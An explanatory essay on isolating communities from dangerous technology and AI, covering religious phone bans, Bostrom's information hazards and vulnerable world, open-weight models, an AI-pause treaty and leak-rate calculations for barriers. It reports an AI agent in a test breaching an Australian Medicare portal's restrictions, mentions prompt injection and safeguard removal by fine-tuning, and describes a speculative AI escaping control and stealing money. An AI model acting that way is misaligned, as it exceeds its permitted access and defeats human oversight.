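# Isolating a society from dangerous technology and knowledge, and governing what passes between communities that use AI

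## What it means to isolate a society

Some Amish churches in the United States and many rabbis of the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) forbid smartphones. Members have still reached an AI chatbot by dialling an ordinary telephone number. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a young Amish man who used his flip phone this way to research an excavator. Israel National News covered an emergency address in which the leader of the Satmar Hasidim said that even rabbi-approved phones could connect to AI and that there were "many victims".

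Isolation here means a policy that limits which technology, people or information may cross a community's boundary, in order to reduce a danger. Such a policy rarely stops all traffic. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear their leaders condemn the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that the original goal was a total ban and that filtering became the compromise. Online business now supports much of the community. The definition excludes a village cut off from its neighbours by mountains, because no policy isolates it, and a tariff that protects local shoemakers, because its purpose isn't to reduce a danger in the relevant sense. To begin with, anything the people who set the policy consider dangerous counts as a danger. They may be wrong, and many outsiders would consider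 some of what Haredi leaders want to keep out to be education.

### Two directions, and three parties who may decide

Protective isolation keeps a danger out of a community, as when a church bans smartphones. Denial keeps a technology or knowledge from leaving those who hold it, as when a firm guards a manufacturing method with locked laboratories and non-disclosure agreements, or a government classifies a weapon design.

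The two fail differently. If one household smuggles in a television, its neighbours still have none, and the church can ask for the set to go. But once an engineer carries out a weapon design, others can copy it, and the holder has no way to get it back. The contrast is weaker when a community is trying to keep out information, because people cannot unlearn what they have read. Frieda Vizel, who guides tours of Hasidic New York, told Keene that Haredi leaders see knowledge about faith and sexuality this way, as a corruption that nobody can undo.

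It also matters who decides. A group may choose to isolate itself, a state may impose isolation on its people, or outsiders may enforce it around a group. In each case, the isolation can run in either direction.

| Who decides | Protective isolation | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| The group itself | Haredi subscribers take phone lines that block certain numbers | A firm binds its staff to secrecy about its methods |
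| A state, over its own people | North Korea punishes people who watch foreign films | A government forbids its firms to export weapons technology |
| Outsiders, around a group | India forbids boats to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive visitors away | The United Nations Security Council forbids North Korea to export arms |

The Haredi phone line shows how chosen isolation can work. A rabbinical committee and Israel's three major mobile companies created a "kosher" phone that blocks messaging, video, radio and internet, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. Subscribers sign agreements that let the committee decide which numbers they can call, one phone company said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The committee is therefore a gatekeeper, meaning the person, body or AI system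 that decides what may cross the boundary. Haredim in the United States have no equivalent body, Israel National News notes, which is one reason telephone access to AI worried the rabbis of Lakewood, New Jersey, so much.

Not everyone in a community that chooses isolation has chosen it themselves. When adults sign for a restricted line, the restriction also applies to their children, who have not agreed to it. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, interviewed a 21-year-old called Malki who had left an insular Hasidic community in Israel about a year earlier. She had grown up believing that the outside world held only heresy, hedonism and drugs, and she was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. While her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, she began asking an AI chatbot what work she might do, how a large family affects people psychologically,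 and how to tell her parents that she was leaving. This is one person's account, and she is glad to have left, but it shows that some members of a group that chooses isolation can experience it much as they would a state's decree.

### How true information can do harm

Much of what Malki learned threatened the community's leaders precisely because it was true. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the standard term for this sort of threat. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause harm. Bostrom deliberately excluded false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. Fraud, propaganda and a chatbot's invented answers are therefore not information hazards, although a community may have good reason to keep them out. The distinction matters in practice because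 a gatekeeper can't counter a correct weapon design with the truth, as they could a false rumour.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Three of his forms matter most for a boundary.

- A *data hazard* lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without the detail. The thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and the mere demonstration that a bomb works tells rivals that the effort can succeed.
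- An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search among them. If defenders talk mainly about viral weapons, they shorten the search.

Some of these forms are harder for a gatekeeper to keep out than others. A blueprint has to travel in a document, a file or an expert's head, and an inspector can at least look for those. An idea can fit in a sentence, so a single visitor can bring it. The controls can also create an attention hazard, since a ban shows people what is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it. He adds that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable and work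 harder to get it. Press coverage can have a similar effect on a small scale. A reader who identified herself as Amish commented on Amish America's article about the telephone chatbot that she had never heard of such a thing.

True information can do harm, most plainly when it makes an enemy stronger. This is the usual reason for withholding knowledge. Bostrom points out that a country's own military research adds to the danger, because spies and imitators eventually acquire the results.

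Other cases involve no enemy. Some social rules hold only while people expect each other to keep them. In a society with little corruption, people benefit from being honest. If they learn that bribery is common, honesty starts to look foolish, so accurate news can leave the society worse off. By the same reasoning, a true report that half of a church's members secretly own smartphones might weaken the church's ban on smartphones more than the phones themselves do.

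Harm can also come from the listener's weaknesses. A vivid description of a fine wine is dangerous to a recovering alcoholic, even if it is accurate. A truth may also cause harm when combined with a false belief. Bostrom imagines a man who does whatever his scripture commands and then learns, correctly, that it commands him to drink sea water. More information may be the better remedy here, because the harm comes from what the man still does not know.

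Whether something is a hazard also depends on whose interests are at stake. When the police learn where a burglar is hiding, the burglar faces an information hazard and everyone else is better off. Similarly, the rabbis saw a chatbot that described life outside as a danger to the community, while Malki saw it as a way to find work and understand her own situation. Anyone who defends a restriction by calling information hazardous should therefore say who it would harm and how.

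Bostrom did not claim that information hazards usually justify control, or try to measure how common or serious they are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information far outweigh its harms and ignorance is often the greater danger. He also warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose access to secrets is the chief source of their power. But he recognized that future science might produce knowledge whose misuse could be catastrophic, and he left open which of these considerations should prevail. His typology can help designers find risks they might overlook, but it cannot show that the benefits of a particular gate outweigh its drawbacks.

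### AI models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes inputs, such as a typed question, and produces outputs, such as an answer. Developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison, so anyone who wants to deny others a model has to guard the weights file above all.

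People use AI through an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain answers. For isolation, the most important fact about a system is where its models run.

An AI model usually runs on a company's servers, as the telephone chatbot does. The user's device sends a question over the internet or a phone line, and the servers send back an answer. The company can refuse requests, watch for abuse, change the model overnight or close an account. A community's gatekeeper also has some control, because they can try to block the phone number or web address that people use to reach the company.

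Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, with no connection to its developer, so the developer cannot see what people do with it. Once the file is inside a society, there is no number or address to block. Users can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Websites that host a dangerous model can take it down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies remain. A company can always release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. It also notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, so at the frontier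 the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the capability, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If the gap stays that size, an ability that only closed models have today will be available for download within about a year. It could become available sooner if thieves stole a company's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, but AI data centres probably could not hold off the best-equipped attackers.

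The features that make open-weight models hard to control also make them attractive to a community that wants control over its own AI. The community can run such a model without internet access, keep private data on the premises and train the model in a small language that large companies neglect. An AI-enabled community is a group whose members get much of their information, advice or protection through AI systems that the group chooses or controls. Many such communities would probably build on open weights, but they would inherit any flaws in the model and have to install corrections themselves. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the people doing it mean no harm and use ordinary data.

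Bengio and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a system that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, doing things on the web or handing work to other agents. An agent may act on a message from outside at once, and attackers can take control of it by hiding instructions in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Exchanging messages between agents therefore exposes two communities to each other in a way that exchanging letters does not, because a person who reads a dangerous letter still has to decide whether to act on it.

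### The decisions to make

Whether isolation protects a society depends first on the danger. Isolation may help against a device that members would carry in, but it does little against external harm, such as fallout from a distant war, which can reach a community that lets nothing in. People disagree about how much weight to give the worst dangers. Bostrom's later argument about a "vulnerable world", in which some new technology lets a few people devastate civilisation, bears directly on that dispute.

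Before spending money on controls, a society should estimate how much will get through them. A ban that stops nine attempts in ten may be enough against a habit but useless against a weapon design.

The choice of controls depends on who applies them. A small community relies on approved phones, filters and the disapproval of neighbours, while a state has border guards and can order network operators to block traffic. Those who hold dangerous knowledge or model weights have to monitor what leaves. Communities with their own AI systems must also judge whether contact between those systems will become riskier as the systems improve, and if so, which messages, models and agents to accept from one another.

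A policy can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because nobody had the right to impose it or because the people inside cannot really leave. Its designer has to settle who may decide and what the isolated are owed, including those born inside, who never agreed to it. Before the policy starts, someone has to determine how to check whether it works, who will see the results and what would end it. This is hardest when the policy also keeps out evidence that it has failed.

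## Deciding which dangers isolation can reduce

Designers of an isolation policy should first imagine that it works perfectly and that no forbidden device, model, person or message ever gets in. If a harm would still happen, stricter enforcement won't help, because the harm doesn't depend on anything the community lets in.

The result of the test depends on what the policy keeps out. A ban on AI does nothing about a disease that somebody designs with AI in another country, but a ban on travellers might delay it. For a ban on AI, the test separates three classes of danger: harm from members' own use of AI, harm from a member who gains a destructive capability, and harm from outside the society. One AI model can pose all three, so a ban may be useless against one danger even if it is sensible against another.

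### Harm from members' own use

A farming cooperative that starts using an AI system for its letters and accounts could come to depend on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this kind of dependence could develop. The system first writes emails and later runs projects and supply chains, because each handover saves time or money. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, so switching the system off becomes harder. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how often or how fast this happens.

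If the cooperative never adopts the system, its members go on doing the accounts and keep the skill. Even an imperfect ban helps, because if one family in ten secretly uses a chatbot, the other nine can still keep books. An imperfect ban limits persuasion in much the same way, since even a very persuasive chatbot has to reach people first, although those it convinces may convince their neighbours. But a ban that comes after ten years of dependence would leave the cooperative with nobody who can do its accounts.

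Hendrycks and his co-authors expect those who refuse to rely on AI to fall behind competitors who use it, and no ban can prevent this. If the cooperative sells its milk on the open market, farms with AI may undercut it. Its members would then keep their skills but lose income, and the ban would make that loss worse. In effect, they would be exchanging harm from use for external harm, and they need to judge which they can better withstand.

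### A destructive capability in a member's hands

In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the cult had limited expertise, and argue that AI could give a similar group the guidance Aum Shinrikyo lacked, including for biological weapons. They report that some leading AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests.

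An embittered resident of an isolated town might want to carry out an attack like this. If the town has kept out every model that could help him, he would have only his own abilities and whatever he can find in the library, which may well not be enough. So isolation can reduce this danger too, but it has to be far stricter than the cooperative's ban, because a single smuggled copy of such a model could be enough.

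Even a perfect ban would protect the town only from attacks that begin inside it. The same man living fifty miles away, with the same model and a contagious disease, would be just as dangerous to the people in the town.

### Harm that arrives from outside

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find information about public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent got past the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened both public files and files that the government had not made public, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, and the portal holds no private data about individuals.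 OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The Australian government did not detect the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and says OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing how its models had behaved. It reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox, and that the public learned of it on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

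The known damage was small, but it came from an agent that nobody in Australia had chosen to use. Australia already banned children under 16 from social media to protect them. Neither that ban nor a ban on Australians using AI would have stopped an American company's test from reaching an Australian server.

Australia had arguably let something in by connecting the portal to the internet. If the agency had kept its internal files on a machine with no connection, the agent could not have reached them that way. So a community can reduce some external harm by cutting connections, but it loses what those connections provided, in this case public access to health statistics.

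Other external harms can reach a community that has no network connection. An engineered disease can arrive with a traveller. A state whose AI discovers a decisive weapon can threaten neighbours that have no AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an AI system that escapes human control, copies itself between data centres and steals money to pay for its own expansion. This last danger is speculative, but if it occurred, it could harm even a village without computers, which would still depend on the outside world for medicine, fuel and peace.

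### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Isolation by distance has failed to protect some civilisations from inventions made elsewhere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the example of the European technologies of ocean travel and warfare that devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Abstaining from those technologies did not protect them. He worries that some future invention could do the same to everyone.

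Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we have no way to un-invent it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

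That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

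He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and also considers how much it would help if one actor decided to be more careful.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Illustration | Effect of one actor's caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that the few who want destruction can achieve it | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials | Almost none |
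| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a strong incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives | Probably little |
| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet several times as much | Almost none |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Some, unless less careful actors follow |

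The case of easily made nuclear bombs shows most clearly why abstention fails. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. This is a guess. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a community of 40,000 people would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing such a person, while the world would have about 8,000 of them. If the weapon were a disease that spreads everywhere, a perfect ban inside the community would remove about 1/200,000 of the danger.

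How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens a whole society depends on how much damage one use can do. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make a single crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Denial does not work much better in Bostrom's thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish. If the bomb had turned out to be easy to make, as Bostrom imagines, Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should keep quiet, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would also have drawn attention to the secret, and even if nobody had leaked it, scientists abroad would have found it for themselves.

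Distance might still be useful after a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented catastrophe would not automatically kill everyone, because populations are scattered and live in different conditions. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere. A remote community that grows its own food could therefore help humanity survive, but its members might suffer terribly, and having such a community is a poor substitute for preventing the disaster.

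### Bostrom's remedies and the danger in them

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and expects little from two of them. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. It would make more sense to hold back particularly dangerous research and speed up protective research, so that defences are ready before the weapons are. Changing what people want would also achieve little against weapons that are easy to make. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few such people could be enough to cause it.

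That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He thinks society might need this sort of control within hours or days of a dangerous discovery, which would leave too little time to build it. One option is to build the system in advance and keep it on standby.

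Policing within each country would not be enough if even one state refused to take part, so he adds global governance strong enough to make every state comply. An isolated community that refused inspection, whether because it valued privacy or simply wanted to be left alone, would then be a possible hiding place for attackers, and the rest of the world would have a reason to enter it by force.

The main objection is that a system able to stop every plot could also stop every protest. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. He also grants that a world government might fall into the hands of a harmful movement and never allow anyone to try an alternative. He leaves open whether these dangers outweigh the benefits, and claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of stronger policing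 and governance.

Surveillance might even create more of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation, in which case a harsh surveillance state could add to the threat. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Because his main illustration is fictional, the proposal is a hypothesis that still needs testing. He would rather map in advance where dangerous technologies lie and work against totalitarianism.

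The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the alarm was justified in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warned that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. This is a good reason not to build the freedom tag now. But it doesn't make abstention an adequate defense, because if a technology did give small groups that power, a community that had merely kept it out would still be exposed.

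### Restraint everywhere

If one actor anywhere can do the damage, restraint everywhere is a natural goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, drafted a treaty to achieve this for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to delay any AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they fear that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival. They expect that a pause might have to last decades.

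The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It has four main parts.

- *Training.* The limits count the arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Coalition authorities would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new training run of that size would be illegal. People could go on using existing models.
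- *Chips.* Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- *Research.* Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations.
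- *Enforcement.* Members would use export controls and sanctions first, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project.

Scher and his co-authors explain why a national pause would not be enough. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused under a pact that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Either pause would be abstention by a very large community, and would fail for much the same reason as abstention by a small community.

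The team includes a ban on research because limits on chips alone would become less effective over time, as better methods keep reducing the computation a given ability requires by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer have to ask permission.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how long governments will be able to impose such limits if they decide to. He also helped write the draft agreement, so his paper is not independent support. He cites estimates of the annual improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, the hundredfold gap between the two limits would close in just over a year.

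His most important argument is that running a model is harder to monitor than training one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, housed in a few large data centres that governments can find and inspect. Once trained, the model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. Under the draft agreement, a cluster that small could be legal without any monitoring. To control the use of a dangerous model, inspectors would need to watch far more sites, including small ones, and tell forbidden uses from innocent ones.

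Destroying a dangerous model after it has been trained does not reliably remove the danger. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. Barnett concludes that the time to act is before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could cause catastrophic harm itself, help to build another model that could, or do either after modification.

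Governments could also lose control in other ways. Smugglers might scatter chips too widely to trace. New methods might let developers train one large model across many small sites. A society that depends on AI might refuse to accept the losses that restraint would bring, which is the same problem the cooperative faces, but on a national scale. Barnett thinks some changes could be reversed, such as the political influence of AI companies, but that it would be almost impossible to undo better training methods or the release of a dangerous model.

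He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. The same uncertainty makes his case hard to check, since for many years the window could seem about to close. This is less of a problem for his immediate proposals, which are milder than the treaty and would not stop AI development now. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor the chips, and talk to each other.

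### The case against a global agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues share the fear of superintelligence but don't believe a voluntary pause would work. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. Each side would keep working because it would suspect the other of doing so in secret. They argue that a treaty would be ineffective without both ways to verify compliance and a threat of force.

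The MIRI draft proposes inspections and enforcement to meet this objection, so the disagreement is largely about whether they would work. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because remote methods are at an early stage. They also accept that covert projects might escape detection, and that leaders could come to fear a secret rival more than the end of the treaty. In that case, the agreement might restrain only those who complied with it.

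Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. Bostrom notes that decades of effort, under a threat that everyone recognised, achieved only limited disarmament. START limited weapons that both countries already had, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to give up large economic benefits to avoid a danger they had not yet seen.

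Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres, and think this threat could keep everyone cautious. They would add controls to keep chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists. But a state must know what its rivals are building to sabotage the right project, so deterrence requires some of the same monitoring as the treaty. A misjudgment could also start a war. Deterrence doesn't help a small community that can't threaten anyone.

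Other critics would reject both plans. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these critics as arguing that restrictions slow innovation and concentrate power, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt the last claim, because power grids and water systems often run outdated software for years, and defences against a new disease take time to develop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would mean losing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and markets, and ending America's lead, and that governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power.

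That answer only works if superintelligence is coming and the danger is as great as they fear. They rely partly on a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence of one step towards catastrophe does not prove that the remaining steps would follow. An agent that opens the wrong files in Australia shows that developers can lose track of what their systems do, but it is very little evidence that a later system could end civilisation.

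## Estimating how much gets through

Isolation could, in principle, keep a destructive AI model off an island. Whether it works in practice depends on the leak rate, which is the share of attempted crossings that get past the controls, or the number that do so each year. The designers need a separate estimate for each route, or way that technology or knowledge can cross the boundary, because searching every suitcase, for example, does not stop someone from passing on knowledge by phone.

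### Listing the routes

| Route | What to count | How to estimate the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Phones and computers that people buy or bring in | Search a random sample of homes or bags |
| Networks | Connections to blocked services | Try to reach a list of blocked services every week |
| Phone lines | Calls to numbers that offer a forbidden service | Check call records and dial newly advertised numbers |
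| Travellers | Visitors and returning members, including what they know | Interview a sample, since no search can reveal what someone remembers |
| Print | Books, magazines and letters | Open a sample of the post |
| Storage media | Memory cards and portable drives | Send decoys through the checkpoint |
| Products with AI built in | Cars, appliances and software updates | Re-examine products after each update |
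| Independent rediscovery | People inside who are working on the same problem | Look at how long other teams took |

A chatbot reached Amish callers through ordinary phone lines, which are easy to overlook because they look harmless. The list includes independent rediscovery because it limits what any barrier can achieve, even though nothing crosses the boundary.

The people who run a barrier can also carry things through it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australia and New Zealand made most arrivals spend 14 days in quarantine, usually in hotels. New Zealand identified 14 escapes of the virus into the community between July 2020 and March 2021. According to *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19*, six began with an infected quarantine worker and three with arrivals who infected each other inside the facilities. The other five began with other border staff, such as port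 workers, or had no known cause. All 12 of Australia's escapes in the same period involved an infected border worker.

The list also goes out of date. A new disease will probably reach a small island nation through a single airport or seaport, as *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* points out, so the nation has few entrances to guard. But by 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concludes that timely quarantine had become unrealistic for most of them.

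The designers cannot work out a leak rate from seizures alone. If guards confiscate 90 phones in a year, they may have caught 90 per cent of 100 phones or 9 per cent of 1,000. The designers also need to know how many phones got in, which they might learn from an anonymous survey or a test with decoys.

Decoy tests estimate the leak rate well when a barrier is leaky but poorly when it is tight. If the guards catch all 300 decoys in a test, the true leak rate could still be 1 per cent, because guards who miss 1 per cent of decoys would catch all 300 about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to catch about 30,000 in a row. The tests will also underestimate the leak rate if real smugglers are better than the testers at getting past the guards.

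### The chance of at least one leak

For some dangers, the most important number is the chance that anything gets in at all. Let *p* be the chance that a single crossing brings the forbidden thing past the controls, and let *n* be the number of crossings. A crossing is safe with probability 1 − *p*. If each crossing is independent of the others, all *n* are safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

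1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an island has 10,000 crossings a year, counting every visitor, parcel and device, innocent or not.

| Chance that one crossing leaks | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

A barrier that lets through 1 crossing in 100,000 will more likely than not fail within ten years. When *p* is small, the chance of failure depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of leaks. Halving the number of visitors (*n*) therefore helps about as much as halving the chance that each visitor brings something in (*p*).

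When there are several routes, the designers can add up the expected leaks from each. Suppose 9,000 of the island's crossings are parcels that leak 1 time in 100,000, and 1,000 are visitors who leak 1 time in 1,000. The parcels contribute 0.09 expected leaks a year and the visitors contribute 1. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 66 per cent. Inspecting parcels perfectly would reduce this only to 63 per cent, while halving the number of visitors would reduce it to 45 per cent.

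These calculations assume that failures are independent, but one shared bypass breaks that assumption. If a smuggler bribes an inspector, everything that inspector handles can get through. The formula can then make the risk look too high or too low. Suppose the island has had ten leaks in ten years, an average of 1 per 10,000 crossings. If the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 63 per cent. If all ten came through the same inspector in the same year, the yearly chance may be closer to 10 per cent, but a bad year brings ten leaks. Measuring *p* before anybody has found a bypass is the more dangerous mistake, because the designers might expect one leak in a century and then get a hundred in a month.

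A better estimate treats the bypass separately. If *c* is the chance that someone finds and uses one during the year, the chance of at least one leak becomes 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *c* at 10 per cent and *p* at 1 in 100,000, the island's yearly risk is about 19 per cent, twice what the simple formula gives. The guards cannot get the risk below 10 per cent by searching parcels more carefully. They would have to make a bypass less likely, for instance by rotating inspectors.

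### When one leak is enough

A barrier that stops 95 per cent of 10,000 attempts lets 500 through. Whether this counts as success depends on how the harm grows.

Some harms grow with average exposure, like the farming cooperative's loss of skills, and a leaky barrier still helps against them. For other harms one leak is enough, because what gets through can copy itself, as a virus does, or people can copy it, as with the weights file of an AI model. Stopping 95 per cent of attempts then achieves very little, since at least one of the 10,000 is almost certain to get through.

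The same distinction mattered to governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a country with an ongoing epidemic, such as the United Kingdom, intercepting 95 per cent of imported cases would have been a good outcome, according to *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*. New Zealand had eliminated the virus, so a single missed case could start a new epidemic. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine likewise reports that travel restrictions did most to limit local transmission early in the pandemic, when many countries had few cases or none.

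Copying inside the boundary can move a danger from one class to the other. Suppose each copy of a forbidden file leads to *R* further copies on average. If *R* is below 1, a single leak produces an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) copies, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the file can keep spreading until most people who want it have it. A community that keeps *R* well below 1 can therefore tolerate some leaks, unless a single copy is enough to cause a catastrophe.

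Models of disease support putting effort inside the boundary. In *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures*, Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025) analysed an infection that travellers carry from one community to another. They proved that a travel ban imposed only once the first outbreak is noticeable has a negligible effect on the final size of the second, because travellers have already brought in enough cases to sustain it. Measures started inside the second community at the same time will very likely prevent a noticeable outbreak there if they reduce transmission enough.

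Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Border controls that wait for the first local detection almost always come too late, because undetected cases have already arrived. Watching for the disease where it starts gives more warning. An island that fears a particular AI model should likewise start its controls when the model appears abroad, rather than when someone finds a copy on the island.

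### How much time a barrier buys

Even a barrier that will eventually fail can buy time. Suppose the number of attempts doubles every *d* years, and the barrier cuts the share that gets through by a factor *F*. Attempts then have to grow *F*-fold before leaks arrive as fast as they would have without the barrier. That takes log₂*F* doublings, so

delay = *d* × log₂*F*

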